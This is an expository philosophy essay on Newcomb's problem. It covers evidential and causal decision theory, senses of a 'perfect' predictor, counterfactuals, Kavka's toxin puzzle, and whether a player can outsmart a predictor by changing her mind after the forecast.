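# Can a decision-maker outsmart a perfect predictor if the game or the decision-maker changes after the prediction?

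## The two boxes, and what it would mean to beat the predictor

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose. A player faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing), and keeps the money. Before the player chooses, a predictor with an excellent record forecasts the choice. The predictor puts the million in the opaque box if the forecast is one-boxing and leaves the box empty if the forecast is two-boxing. The player knows all of this except the forecast.

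Many people who encounter the problem propose ways around it, such as thinking like a one-boxer until the predictor has shut the box and then taking both, looking inside the box before choosing, or letting a coin decide. Whether a trick like this can work depends on what the predictor forecast, what information it used, and what happens between the forecast and the choice. It also depends on what counts as beating a predictor, which is harder to define than it seems.

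William Newcomb, a physicist at the Livermore laboratory in California, devised the problem in 1960 but never published it. In Wolpert and Benford (2010), *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, Gregory Benford, who wrote papers with Newcomb, reports that Newcomb would take only the closed box, because "why fight a God-like being?" According to Slate's *Thinking inside the boxes* (2002), the philosopher Robert Nozick heard about the problem at a cocktail party. He published the first article on it in 1969. Martin Gardner described the problem in his *Scientific American* column in July 1973, and many readers wrote in. Gardner gave his March 1974 column, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, to Nozick to answer the letters. Of the first 148 letters, 89 favoured one box and 37 favoured both. Five writers recommended cheating, 13 thought the conditions impossible or inconsistent, and four held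 that the predictor could not exist. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, by contrast, more chose two boxes (39.0%) than one (31.2%).

### The rules, moment by moment

The statistician Radford Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, describes the game as one that people could stage, in three steps. The predictor first examines the player, gathering information such as head size, details of the brain or old course grades. The predictor then makes the forecast, fills the opaque box or leaves it empty, and seals it, after which the predictor can't change the contents. Finally, the player sits in another room with pencil, paper and plenty of time, and chooses one box or two. Neal points out that the player must have time to think after the box is sealed, because earlier thoughts might influence the forecast, and then one-boxers and two-boxers would have nothing to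 disagree about. Any trick for beating the predictor has to exploit the gap between the examination and the choice.

R is the predictor's accuracy, meaning the probability that the forecast is right given the act the player chooses. Neal sensibly sets R equal for one-boxers and two-boxers. If almost all players were two-boxers, a predictor with no skill could have a high overall success rate by forecasting two-boxing for everybody. A perfect predictor has an R of 1, though "perfect" can refer to several different abilities.

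With M for the sum that may be in the opaque box ($1,000,000) and K for the sum in the transparent one ($1,000), the game has four outcomes:

| | Predictor forecast one-boxing (opaque box holds M) | Predictor forecast two-boxing (opaque box empty) |
|---|---|---|
| Player takes the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Player takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The forecast is right in the cells with $1,000,000 and $1,000, and wrong in the other two.

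### Two arguments and two theories

The case for one-boxing starts from the predictor's record. Nearly everyone who takes only the opaque box finds a million in it, and nearly everyone who takes both boxes finds it empty. So a one-boxer can expect about a million and a two-boxer about a thousand.

The case for two-boxing is that the player's choice cannot change what is already in the boxes. If the million is there, two-boxing yields $1,001,000 and one-boxing yields $1,000,000. If it is not, two-boxing yields $1,000 and one-boxing yields nothing. Two-boxing therefore dominates, which is decision theorists' term for an option that does better in every possible state.

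But reasoning by dominance can go badly wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who does not study because he reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail. He forgets that studying changes his chance of passing. Two theories of rational choice correct this reasoning in different ways.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act that would be the best news, using probabilities conditional on the act. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act cannot influence. Gallow, in *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, a review of a collection of essays, gives the formulas side by side. For an act A, and states S₁, S₂ and so on that A does not influence:

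EDT: value of A = Σ Pr(Sᵢ | A) × V(Sᵢ & A)

CDT: value of A = Σ Pr(Sᵢ) × V(Sᵢ & A)

V is the worth of an outcome to the player, measured here in dollars. The formulas differ only in which probability they use: EDT uses the probability of the state given the act, and CDT uses the unconditional probability of the state. The student's act does influence the result, so both theories favour studying. (A causal theorist would describe his states differently, as the ways in which passing might depend on study.) In Newcomb's problem, the states are the two possible contents of the opaque box, and the theories recommend different choices.

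Take R = 0.9. Under EDT the sums, which Neal works through, are:

One-boxing: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000

Two-boxing: 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

In general one-boxing is worth R × M, and two-boxing is worth (1 − R) × M + K, since the two-boxer always gets K and gets M only when the predictor errs. One-boxing comes out ahead when

R × M > (1 − R) × M + K, that is, when R > ½ + K/(2M).

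With the standard amounts, the threshold is 0.5005, barely better than chance. If M were only ten times K, it would be 0.55. Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right 60% of the time. Neal thinks Nozick was wrong and expects that many people would still take one.

R describes the predictor's accuracy with players in general, but EDT uses a player's own probabilities, given everything she knows. A player who believes she is a special case may therefore need a different R. Neal imagines a new philosophy graduate student who used to be a military intelligence officer. A predictor could be right about 99% of philosophy graduate students but have no skill with someone like her. If she believes this, she can't use 99% as R in her EDT calculation.

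CDT's recommendation doesn't depend on R. Let p be the player's probability, at the moment of choice, that the million is in the box. One-boxing is worth p × M and two-boxing is worth p × M + K, so two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever p is.

### Why the dispute has lasted

Nozick sided with dominance mainly because of a medical story, which he retold in Gardner's column. A man does not know which of two men is his father. One of them died young of an inherited disease, and the gene for it also inclines people towards scholarship. The son would rather be an academic than a baseball player, but an academic career would be evidence that he has the gene. Nozick called it "perfectly wild" to choose baseball for that reason, since the choice cannot change who his father was. If correlation without influence is no reason to choose baseball, it is hard to see why it should be a reason to take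 only one box.

Nozick rightly did not think the parallel settled the question. Whatever makes the gene case easy and Newcomb's case hard might also justify a different answer in each, so anyone who offers the parallel should explain why the gene case is clearer.

One-boxers ask two-boxers why they are not rich if they are so clever. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), the philosopher David Lewis replied that two-boxers never had a choice about the million: their opaque boxes were already empty when they chose, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational." He conceded that this would not persuade a committed one-boxer and called the result a standoff. William Bamberger, an economist who wrote to Gardner, had identified the disagreement more precisely. He said that the one-boxer compares the average winnings of people who choose one box with those of people who choose two, rather than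 the payoffs available to a single individual. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) makes the same distinction in statistical terms, between how people who in fact perform an act fare and how people would fare if an outside intervention made them all perform it.

Wolpert and Benford think the two camps are playing different games. In the one-boxer's game, the predictor sets how closely forecasts track choices, and the player sets only how likely each choice is. In the two-boxer's game, the player can choose independently of the forecast. Nobody can play both at once. If choice and forecast were statistically independent, as in the two-boxer's game, one-boxers and two-boxers would be equally likely to find the million. But their chances are R and 1 − R, where R is the predictor's accuracy, so R would have to be one half.

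According to Neal, a two-boxer need not deny the predictor's skill. A forecast can be correlated with a choice that has no influence on it, because both may result from the same earlier facts about the player. A causal theorist accepts this correlation but leaves it out when calculating the expected utility of each option. That seems right, and it means that two-boxers can regard themselves as thoroughly predictable.

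### What counts as outsmarting

Falsifying a forecast means acting differently from what the predictor forecast, whether or not one gains by it. Outsmarting the predictor means falsifying the forecast on purpose and gaining by it. In Newcomb's problem, the only way to do this is to deliberately take both boxes after the predictor has forecast one-boxing and filled the opaque box. The player then leaves with $1,001,000, only $1,000 more than an honest one-boxer gets. If the predictor foresees the trick, the player leaves with $1,000, which is $999,000 less than the honest one-boxer gets.

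A person can prove a predictor wrong and be poorer for it. Someone whom the predictor expects to take both boxes can take only the opaque box and find it empty. A person who cared enough about proving the predictor wrong might accept the loss. Nozick noticed that no reader had argued for one-boxing because it brings either a million or proof that the predictor is fallible. Isaac Asimov wrote in to say that he would take both boxes as a vote for free will, but he expected the opaque box to be empty, in which case his choice would have matched the prediction.

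A two-boxer who wins by luck can easily be mistaken for one who outsmarted the predictor. Of 1,000 two-boxers who face a predictor with an R of 0.9, about 100 will leave with $1,001,000. Some of them will have had a plan and will credit it. But the predictor gets a tenth of two-boxers wrong anyway, so one winner with a plan is very weak evidence that the plan works. Better evidence would be that the predictor is wrong more often about two-boxers who use the plan than about those who don't.

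Causal theorists advise taking both boxes, but they don't expect to outsmart the predictor by doing so. Many of Gardner's correspondents took the advice for a trick, and objected that the predictor would have foreseen the argument and left the opaque box empty. Nozick replied that the person who makes the argument believes this too, and expects to end up with $1,000, but still thinks that taking both boxes is best. Lewis also said plainly that two-boxers know what to expect. As Gallow observes, causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes whether or not anyone can predict the player.

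EDT is more useful for detecting a real way to beat the predictor, because its verdict depends on whether the choice is predictable. If a player could take both boxes in a way the predictor couldn't foresee, doing so would no longer be evidence that the opaque box is empty, and an evidential theorist would take both too. So an argument for two-boxing that persuades only causal theorists doesn't show that a player can beat the predictor.

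### Questions for a claimed escape

Gardner's column included a letter from Robert Pitkin, a magazine editor, describing a scheme in which a numerologist called Dr. Matrix uses a device to scan the boxes. He takes whichever ones contain money and never opens an empty one. Pitkin declared this a victory for free will. Answering five questions in order is enough to judge the scheme.

1. **What did the predictor forecast?** It may be the act itself, whatever happens in between, or only what the player would do if nothing outside the examined information intervened. A correct forecast of the act already allows for the scanner. Pitkin needs the other kind.
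2. **From what information?** An examination of Dr. Matrix's character might miss the device. One that covered his luggage and his plans would not.
3. **What changed afterwards?** Perhaps nothing. If he meant all along to bring the scanner, his plan was there at the examination for the predictor to find.
4. **Could the predictor have foreseen the change?** Pitkin stipulates that the Being did not anticipate the scanner and may not take it into account. Nozick asked what prevents the Being from doing so. A predictor who does will leave the opaque box empty, since Dr. Matrix would take both boxes if it were full, and he will go home with $1,000.
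5. **Did the player gain by it, on purpose?** If the predictor overlooked the scanner and filled the box, Dr. Matrix has $1,001,000 and has it by design. He has outsmarted that predictor.

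## What a perfect predictor is perfect at

Dr. Matrix can beat only a predictor who overlooks his scanner, and many people would say that a perfect predictor overlooks nothing. But writers on Newcomb's problem use "perfect" and "infallible" in at least four senses, and whether an escape is possible may depend on the sense.

### Four grades of perfection

In the weakest sense, a perfect predictor is one that has never yet been wrong. *Contingent free choice* (Fourny, 2019) describes a predictor that has made a thousand correct forecasts in a thousand games. This is strong evidence of skill, but a predictor with an R of 0.999 would have about a 37% chance of the same record. The record is also evidence only about the kind of player who has played so far. If none of those players brought a scanner, we don't know how well the predictor does against players who bring one.

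Nozick asked only for near-certainty. His player has "enormous confidence" in the predictor, and Neal quotes him as requiring that it be "almost certain to be correct." The predictor's unbroken record is there to support the player's confidence. Newcomb did not insist on perfection either, according to Wolpert and Benford. Many later authors ask for much less. Neal lists several who set the predictor's reliability at 90%, one of whom calls that "highly accurate."

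A predictor may also happen to be right in every game, past and future. Fischer (2001), in *Critical Notice*, a reply to the philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel, calls such a predictor "merely inerrant." It never errs in the actual world but does err in some possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have gone.

In the strongest sense, a perfect predictor cannot be wrong in any possible world. Fischer reserves the word "infallible" for this sense. Craig (1987), in *Divine Foreknowledge and Newcomb's Paradox*, means the same thing when he puts God in the predictor's place and calls God's foreknowledge "essentially infallible."

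Authors use these terms differently. In *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem*, Ahmed (2015) uses "infallible" for a predictor that is in fact correct, which Fischer calls inerrant, but adds that the player is certain of this. Readers need to know which sense an author means before they can assess a claim that an infallible predictor can or can't be beaten.

A player could outsmart an inerrant predictor, one that is never in fact wrong, but no player ever will. If the predictor is unable to be wrong, outsmarting it is impossible. This difference matters to arguments about free will, but it should not change what a player expects. Someone who is sure that the predictor is in fact right should expect every trick to fail, whether or not it could have worked. A trick has some chance only if the predictor merely has a good record or is nearly certain to be right, and the size of that chance depends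 on the evidence about tricks of that kind.

### "Will not" and "cannot"

If the predictor is unable to be wrong, some people conclude that the player has no choice. The quickest argument for this contains a mistake. From the predictor's infallibility we know that:

Necessarily, if the predictor forecasts one-boxing, you take one box.

It does not follow that:

If the predictor forecasts one-boxing, you necessarily take one box.

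With F for the forecast of one-boxing, A for the act and □ for "necessarily," the first sentence is □(F → A) and the second is F → □A. The first rules out only the combination of a one-box forecast and a two-box choice, while the second rules out two-boxing altogether. Inferring the second from the first is the same mistake as concluding that anyone I see sitting down was unable to stand. Necessarily, if I see you sitting, you are sitting. But you could have stood up, and then I would have seen you standing.

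Craig points out that if God foreknows that you will take one box, it follows that you *will* not take both, but not that you *could* not take both.

Removing the slip doesn't dispose of the worry completely. Craig quotes the philosopher Don Locke, who has a better argument because he adds a premise about time. Once the predictor has made a forecast, Locke says, it is no longer possible for him to make the other one, and if he is absolutely infallible, it is then "equally impossible" for the player to make the other choice. Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

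1. Nobody can now do anything that would require the forecast to have been different.
2. Necessarily, if the predictor forecast one-boxing, the player takes one box.
3. So, if the predictor forecast one-boxing, the player cannot now take both.

This argument does not confuse the two sentences above. Anyone who resists it has to reject a premise, and Craig rejects the first. He thinks that God's past belief depends on the player's choice, because the choice makes the belief true. If the player had been going to take both boxes, God would have believed that instead. Craig denies that this is backward causation, because the relation between a fact and a true statement about it is not causal. That seems right about statements. But the story also requires events to depend on one another, since God's past belief has to depend on the choice and the million dollars has to depend on that belief.

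Fischer accepts the first premise. He holds that people can perform only acts that would continue the actual past. If the past contains a forecast from an infallible predictor, only one of the two choices is open to the player, though she doesn't know which.

The remaining worry assumes that the past is fixed in Fischer's sense and that the predictor cannot be wrong. If the predictor is merely right every time, the second assumption is false. The player could take both boxes after a forecast that they would take only one, and the predictor would then have been wrong, although this never happens.

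The older worry that earlier causes settle our choices would arise even in a world without predictors. Nozick, in Gardner's column, points out that determinism and predictability can each exist without the other. A predictor who could see ahead in time might foresee a choice that nothing caused. And events might follow strict laws that no procedure could compute, so that nobody could predict them even in principle.

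### The act, or the examined state

Suppose that when the predictor examines a player, she intends to take one box. As she walks to the boxes, a branch falls on her head, and in a daze she takes both. Did she beat a perfect predictor?

Suppose first that the predictor perfectly forecasts the act itself. Then it allowed for the branch and forecast two-boxing, so the opaque box is empty and she goes home with $1,000. The same holds if we replace the branch with a stroke, a persuasive letter or a change in the rules, because all that matters is what the player finally does. A story in which she outsmarts this predictor contradicts itself, since the predictor is by definition never wrong about the act.

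Now suppose the predictor forecasts only from the examined state and allows for nothing outside it. The examination showed a one-boxer, so the opaque box is full, and she takes both boxes and leaves with $1,001,000. She has falsified the forecast, but she hasn't outsmarted the predictor, since she didn't do it on purpose. The predictor was perfect at predicting what she would do if nothing outside the examined state affected her, not at predicting what she would actually do. It was right that she would have taken one box without the branch.

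Every claimed escape faces this dilemma. People who propose one often assume a predictor who is never wrong about what anyone does, because that makes the puzzle striking, and then introduce an event that the predictor had no way of knowing about. They can make either assumption, but not both.

The distinction also affects how we should interpret R, which scores forecasts against what players actually do. A predictor might read every examined player correctly, with half disposed to take one box and half to take both. If events after the examination then make one player in 200 in each group choose the other way, the predictor's R is 0.995, and the missing half a per cent is due entirely to those events. If no such events occur, the same predictor will have an unbroken record.

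A being who sees the future could forecast the act itself. Craig quotes Nozick as saying that with such a being "there is no problem," and the player should take only the opaque box. A predictor who has to rely on what it can examine is in a weaker position. George Fredericks, a physicist who wrote to Gardner, objected that such a predictor could not foresee every light signal that would reach the player's eyes. Light from the Sun takes about eight minutes to arrive. If the forecast is made at noon and the player chooses at ten past, a flash on the Sun at noon can reach her in time to affect her choice, but no signal from it could have reached the predictor by noon. The predictor might try to forecast the flash from the Sun's earlier state, but the flash may also depend on things so far away that no signal from them has arrived yet.

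Fredericks took this to show that the problem is physically impossible, but it shows only that a physical predictor can't guarantee a forecast of the act. Flashes on the Sun rarely affect anyone's choice of boxes, so a forecast from a thorough examination could still be very reliable. A wider examination leaves fewer outside influences that could upset the forecast, so someone who claims that the decision-maker can escape the prediction has to identify an influence the examination didn't cover.

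### Would the forecast have been wrong, or different?

Suppose a player takes only the opaque box, finds $1,000,000 in it, and leaves the other $1,000 behind. There are two answers to what would have happened if she had taken both boxes. One is that she would have had $1,001,000, because the million was already there. The other is that she would have had only $1,000, because the predictor would have foreseen that she would take both and left the opaque box empty.

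Fourny sets out the two answers formally. Write A₁ and A₂ for taking one box and taking both, P₁ and P₂ for the corresponding forecasts, and A > B for "if A were the case, B would be." Following Lewis, A > B is true if B holds in the closest possible world in which A holds. In the actual world our player took one box and the predictor forecast it, so A₁ and P₁ are true. The two answers add different conditionals:

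The forecast would have been wrong: A₂ > P₁

The forecast would have been different: A₂ > P₂

Two-boxers rely on the first assumption and one-boxers on the second. Fourny calls the first independent free choice, since it holds the past fixed whatever the player does. He calls the second contingent free choice, meaning that the player could have acted otherwise, but the forecast would still have been correct. Neither assumption requires the choice to cause the forecast.

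*Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* (Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy, 2015) extends the second assumption to games in which players take turns and can see every earlier move. In one example, Peter first decides whether to trust Mary. If he doesn't, both get 0. If he does, Mary can cooperate, so that both get 1, or cheat, so that she gets 2 and he gets −1. In standard game theory, Mary treats Peter's move as fixed, so she would cheat. Peter expects this, so he doesn't trust her, and both get 0. But suppose Mary thinks Peter would have foreseen whatever she was going to do. Then she reasons that if she were going to cheat, he would not have trusted her, and she would have 0. So she cooperates, and both get 1.

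An outcome that survives this kind of reasoning is a perfect prediction equilibrium. Fourny and colleagues prove that every game of the type they study has exactly one, provided no player is indifferent between any two outcomes. They also prove that no other outcome is better for both players.

Mary is in much the same position as a player in front of a full box. Peter has already trusted her, and she could take the extra money. She doesn't because she believes that if she were going to take it, Peter would not have trusted her. But the theory assumes Peter's foresight rather than establishing it. If Peter predicted Mary's behaviour from an examination and something later changed her mind, he would already have trusted her, and she would get her 2.

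Fourny and colleagues say that one-boxers and two-boxers are equally rational and merely make different assumptions. When we know how a predictor works, we can also ask what would have made the player choose differently. If she had been a greedier person all along, the examination would have shown it, and the forecast would have been different. If a branch had hit her after the examination and changed her choice, the forecast would have been wrong. To outsmart the predictor, a player needs something that changes her choice and that the examination would miss, as it would miss the branch. Most plans are more like the greed.

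Philosophers disagree about which conditional a player should use when deciding. According to Craig, Lewis held that the closest world is normally one with the same past, so the forecast stays the same and becomes wrong. Terence Horgan replied that in Newcomb's problem the closest world is one in which the predictor is still right. He argued that the player is almost certain that the predictor is right in the actual world, so worlds in which the predictor errs are irrelevant to her decision. Ellery Eells objected that this argument assumes its conclusion. Horgan denied this but later called the whole debate a "hopeless stalemate."

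Craig thinks that Horgan gave up too early. An argument for one reading of the disputed conditionals should not rest on those conditionals, and only Horgan offers one that doesn't. A two-boxer can still answer that Horgan has shown which worlds are likely to be actual, not what the player's act would bring about. We don't need to settle this to judge whether an escape works. Lewis says that the forecast *would* have been wrong if the player had done otherwise, not that any player will do otherwise than the predictor forecast.

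Craig argues that the dispute disappears if the predictor cannot be wrong. No possible world combines a forecast of one-boxing with a choice of two boxes, so there is none to find, even using Lewis's way of comparing worlds.

### One game or two

Wolpert and Benford give a formal argument for their claim that the two camps are playing incompatible games. They call the one-boxer Fearful and the two-boxer Realist. Let y be the choice and g the forecast. By the rules of probability we can write their joint probability in either of two ways:

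P(y, g) = P(g | y) × P(y)

P(y, g) = P(y | g) × P(g)

These are mathematically equivalent, but the games differ in who controls what. In Fearful's game, the predictor sets P(g | y) and the player sets P(y). In Realist's game, the predictor sets P(g) and the player sets P(y | g), which she can make the same whatever the forecast.

An example shows why these powers conflict. Let R be 0.9, and let the player be equally likely to take one box or two. The four combinations then have these probabilities:

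| | Takes one box | Takes both |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of one-boxing | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Forecast of two-boxing | 0.05 | 0.45 |

The player takes one box with probability 0.9 if the forecast is one-boxing and 0.1 if it is two-boxing. Her choice therefore depends on the forecast, but Realist's game requires the two to be independent. Wolpert and Benford prove that this conflict arises for every R above one half, unless the player is certain to take one box or certain to take both. They therefore call the predictor's perfection a "red herring."

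They illustrate the disagreement by reversing the order of events. In this version, the being fills the box after learning what was chosen, perhaps by watching the choice. The equations stay the same. Fearful now worries that the being will see his choice, while Realist has to believe that he can hide his completely, so that the being can only guess.

Neal objects that Realist's game leaves out the defining feature of Newcomb's problem, which is that the predictor has some skill. He points out that causal theorists can accept that skill and still take both boxes.

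Neal is right about two-boxers of this kind, who are playing the same game as everyone else. But Wolpert and Benford's Realist describes the player who expects to outsmart the predictor well. That player needs a choice that doesn't follow the usual correlation. Saying that the choice is made freely after the box is sealed doesn't provide one, just as saying that a choice is free doesn't hide it from someone who is watching.

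### Whether certainty should change the choice

Many people would take both boxes against a predictor who sometimes errs, but only one against a predictor who never does. Ahmed argues that this is irrational if "never errs" means that the predictor is certain to be right about the choice actually made. He attributes the pattern's appeal to a well-documented cognitive illusion. He cites the economist Maurice Allais, so he presumably means the one associated with Allais's work, in which people give a rise in probability from 99% to 100% far more weight than an equal rise lower on the scale.

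We can check the claim against both theories. On evidential decision theory the options are worth:

| R | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| 0.999999 | $999,999 | $1,001 |
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

Under evidential decision theory, the advantage of one-boxing grows by only $2 between the last two rows. Under causal decision theory, two-boxing is ahead by $1,000 in every row. Neither advantage jumps when the prediction becomes certain, so a player who changes their choice at that point is following neither theory.

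Such a player might say that certainty rules out getting $1,001,000 or nothing, which leaves a choice between $1,000,000 and $1,000. But she is already almost sure of this against a predictor who errs once in a million games. It is hard to see why the argument from dominance should work when the chance of an error is one in a million but fail when it is zero, so if it fails at certainty, it probably fails before that too. According to Craig, Lewis accepted the argument even at certainty, and would take both boxes knowing that he would get only $1,000.

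Ahmed's conclusion does not cover an infallible predictor, one who cannot be wrong, and Fischer thinks the right choice changes in that case. If the predictor is merely inerrant, one who could be wrong but never is, he accepts the dominance argument and takes both boxes, since both choices are open whatever the forecast was. The argument fails against an infallible predictor because the player can only make the choice that was forecast. She doesn't know which choice that is, but she would be much better off in the world where she takes one box, so Fischer thinks that is the rational choice.

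Sobel, who had published *Infallible predictors* (1988), responded in his book *Puzzles for the Will* (1998). Fischer reports that Sobel agreed about two-boxing against an inerrant predictor but raised two objections about the infallible one. The first was that a player who knows that only one option is open has nothing to decide. If I am sure that one of two doors is sealed shut but don't know which, I can wonder which door I will leave by and hope for the better prize, but I can't deliberate about it. The second was that, on Fischer's own principles, whatever the player does is rational by default because it is the only thing she can do.

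Fischer reasonably answers the first complaint by distinguishing *making* a choice from *having* one. A person facing the two doors could still ask which one she has better reason to choose, even if only one will open. His answer to the second is less convincing. He concedes that, whatever the forecast, the player's only open option is also her best open option. To recommend taking one box, he has to compare the worlds in which she makes each choice and pick the one she would rather be in. That is very close to the evidential theorist's rule of choosing the act that would be the best news, which Fischer does not follow when the predictor is merely inerrant.

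Sobel's position is compatible with Ahmed's conclusion. He takes both boxes whether the predictor is usually right or in fact always right, and he thinks the question of what to do does not arise when the predictor cannot be wrong. Fischer's view is harder to defend. Suppose two players are each certain that the prediction about her is correct. One faces an inerrant predictor, takes both boxes on Fischer's advice and gets $1,000. The other faces an infallible predictor, takes one box and gets $1 million. Their situations differ only in that the first predictor could have made a mistake, though both players are sure it did not.

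Neal declines to consider R = 1. He does not see how a perfect predictor is possible in the real world, though he thinks a predictor could come close by simulating the player's thoughts, which nobody can do at present. Even if a perfect predictor is physically possible, he finds it hard to see how a player could be absolutely certain of facing one. This second reason is more important, because a player has to decide by her own probabilities, and no finite run of correct forecasts would justify setting the chance of an error at exactly zero.

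## Changing your mind after the prediction

In the simplest plan for beating the predictor, the player resolves to take only the opaque box and keeps that resolution while the predictor examines her. After the predictor seals the box, she changes her mind and takes both boxes. If the predictor expected her to take only the opaque box, she gets $1,001,000.

Simon Burgess, in *The Newcomb problem* (2004), gives advice that sounds much like this plan. He divides the game into two stages, before and after the predictor has finished gathering its information. In the first stage, the player can still influence what goes into the opaque box, and she makes the million as likely as possible by committing to one-boxing. In the second stage, she can no longer influence it, and Burgess thinks she should take both boxes.

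He defends the second half by arguing that the sum favouring one-boxing, R × M, relies on evidence the player would have only if she took one box. While she is deliberating, she has not taken one box, so that evidence is hypothetical. If she uses only the evidence she actually has, two-boxing has the higher expected payoff, whatever that evidence suggests about the contents of the box. An evidential theorist won't accept this, because the evidential calculation is meant to take account of what each act would indicate. The first half of the advice is much less controversial. A commitment made before the examination helps to cause the forecast, so both theories favour it.

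Each half is sensible advice for someone. A reader who might one day meet a predictor is in the first stage and has good reason to become a one-boxer. Someone who first hears of the game after the examination is in the second stage, when it is too late for a commitment to help her. But one player cannot follow both halves, because she has not committed to one-boxing if she fully expects to take both boxes as soon as the examination ends.

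### What the examination finds

In *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion*, Slezak (2005) interprets Burgess's two stages as an attempt to trick the predictor by separating the commitment from the real choice. He replies that a reliable predictor will anticipate "such a sneaky strategy."

For example, suppose a computer program is written to answer "one box" when asked what it would do in Newcomb's problem, but to take both boxes when it actually plays. A programmer who reads all the code before filling the opaque box will leave it empty. The program's answer would mislead only someone who questioned it without reading the code.

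A player who plans to switch is in the same position. During the examination, she has both a resolution to take one box and a plan to abandon that resolution, and she will act on the plan. A predictor who reads plans will therefore predict that she takes both boxes.

Resolving to take one box and then taking both works only if the predictor detects the player's resolution but misses her intention to abandon it. Suppose the predictor's scanner has broken, so it just asks the player what she will do and believes her. One-boxers and two-boxers would agree that she should say "one box" and then take both. But she beats this predictor by lying, and she never needs to change her mind. A predictor that relies on head size and old course grades would miss her intention to switch, but it would also miss her resolution, so the resolution gains her nothing.

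It also has to miss that intention nearly every time. Say that the predictor forecasts one-boxing for sincere one-boxers with probability R, and for players with the plan with probability t. A sincere one-boxer can expect R × M, and a planner can expect t × M + K. The planner does better when

t × M + K > R × M, that is, when t > R − K/M.

With the standard amounts and an R of 0.9, t has to be above 0.899, so the planner must pass for a one-boxer almost exactly as often as real one-boxers do. Even if she passes half the time, she can expect only $501,000, compared with $900,000 for a sincere one-boxer.

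Slezak also makes the stronger and less plausible claim that the only relevant brain state is the one at the moment of decision, so a predictor who used an earlier state would be using the wrong one. But we often predict people's behaviour from earlier states. A doctor whose patient has abandoned every diet for ten years can predict that he will abandon the next one. Burgess can reasonably assume a gap between the examined state and the choice, but his two-stage player gains nothing from it because she already has her reason for switching when the predictor examines her.

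### The toxin puzzle

The plan may fail before anyone reads it, because the player must form a resolution that she means to break. Kavka (1983) asks in *The Toxin Puzzle* whether anyone can do that.

An eccentric billionaire shows you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you $1 million tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner, which you trust completely, will check at midnight whether you have that intention. You don't have to drink the toxin to keep the money. It will already be in your account by the afternoon, and you are free to change your mind.

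Kavka argues that you can't win the money by planning to intend tonight to drink the toxin and then change your mind tomorrow. Intending to do something is incompatible with planning not to do it, so under this plan you at most "intend to intend" to drink the toxin.

According to Kavka, an intention is a disposition to act, based on reasons for acting. The million dollars gives you a reason to *intend* to drink the toxin, but you have no reason to *drink* it, and the illness is a good reason not to. You can't form the intention by commanding yourself to at midnight, just as you can't make yourself believe whatever you would like to believe.

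In *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence* (2012), Burgess points out that the toxin puzzle resembles Newcomb's problem in that you can have a reason to intend to do something without having a reason to do it. This fairly describes his own two-stage player, which suggests that she has the same trouble as the toxin drinker.

But the two problems reward different things. The billionaire pays for what you intend at midnight, so nothing you do afterwards can show that the scanner was wrong. If you sincerely intended to drink the toxin and changed your mind in the morning, the scanner's reading was still correct and you keep the money. A predictor in Newcomb's problem tries to forecast what you will do. Suppose a man sincerely intends every night to get up at six and never does. Kavka's billionaire would pay him for the intention, but a predictor who knew his habits would forecast that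 he would stay in bed.

The difference matters most for a change of mind that nobody planned:

| | Toxin puzzle | Newcomb's problem, forecast from the examined state | Newcomb's problem, forecast of the act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere, and follows through | $1,000,000 and a day's illness | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Sincere, then changes her mind without having planned to | $1,000,000 and no illness | $1,001,000 if something outside the examined state caused the change, otherwise $1,000 | $1,000 |
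| Plans all along to change her mind | No money and no illness | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Kavka also removes any evidence connecting drinking with being paid. In his story, you hope to learn that earlier recipients of the offer won the million if and only if they drank the toxin. Your nephew, a private investigator, finds that there were no earlier recipients, or that the winners drank less often than the losers. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor's record gives an evidential theorist a reason to take one box, so she can form the intention without any trick, but the toxin drinker has no comparable reason to drink.

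A less accurate scanner would make the billionaire easier to cheat. Wapner (2024) replaces it with a lie detector and reports that current estimates of such tests' accuracy range from 70% to 80% for both true and false statements. At 80%, someone who falsely claims that she intends to drink would have a 20% chance of getting the million, worth $200,000 on average. She would get this money by lying, and planning to change her mind would still not give her the intention to drink.

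### Commitments before and after the examination

In Kavka's story, your son, a Pentagon strategist, suggests giving yourself a separate reason to drink the toxin. You could promise someone who would never release you that you'll drink it, sign an agreement to give everything you own to your least favourite political party if you don't, or hire a hitman to kill you if you don't. Your daughter, a lawyer, then reads the billionaire's contract and finds that it forbids such outside incentives. It also forbids hiring a hypnotist to implant the intention, and forgetting the main facts of the situation.

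Kavka has to exclude these methods because they would work. Each of the son's suggestions gives you a reason to drink that will still apply tomorrow afternoon, so you can sincerely intend to drink. The usual rules of Newcomb's problem allow such arrangements, and a player who makes one before the examination can do what Burgess recommends for the first stage.

Suppose a causal theorist signs a contract, before the examination, to pay a friend $5,000 if she takes both boxes. When she faces the boxes, taking the second would gain her $1,000 but cost her $5,000, so she leaves it. A predictor who finds the contract will forecast one-boxing. If R is 0.9, she can expect $900,000. Without the contract, she would take both boxes and could expect only $101,000. Signing is therefore rational under both theories, even if drawing up the contract costs up to $799,000.

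If she signs the same contract after the predictor has sealed the box, signing can't affect the contents. By her own theory, the contract costs her $1,000 because it makes her leave the transparent box behind. The predictor may have filled the box because it foresaw that she would sign. But then the forecast resulted from whatever already made her likely to sign when the predictor examined her, not from the signature.

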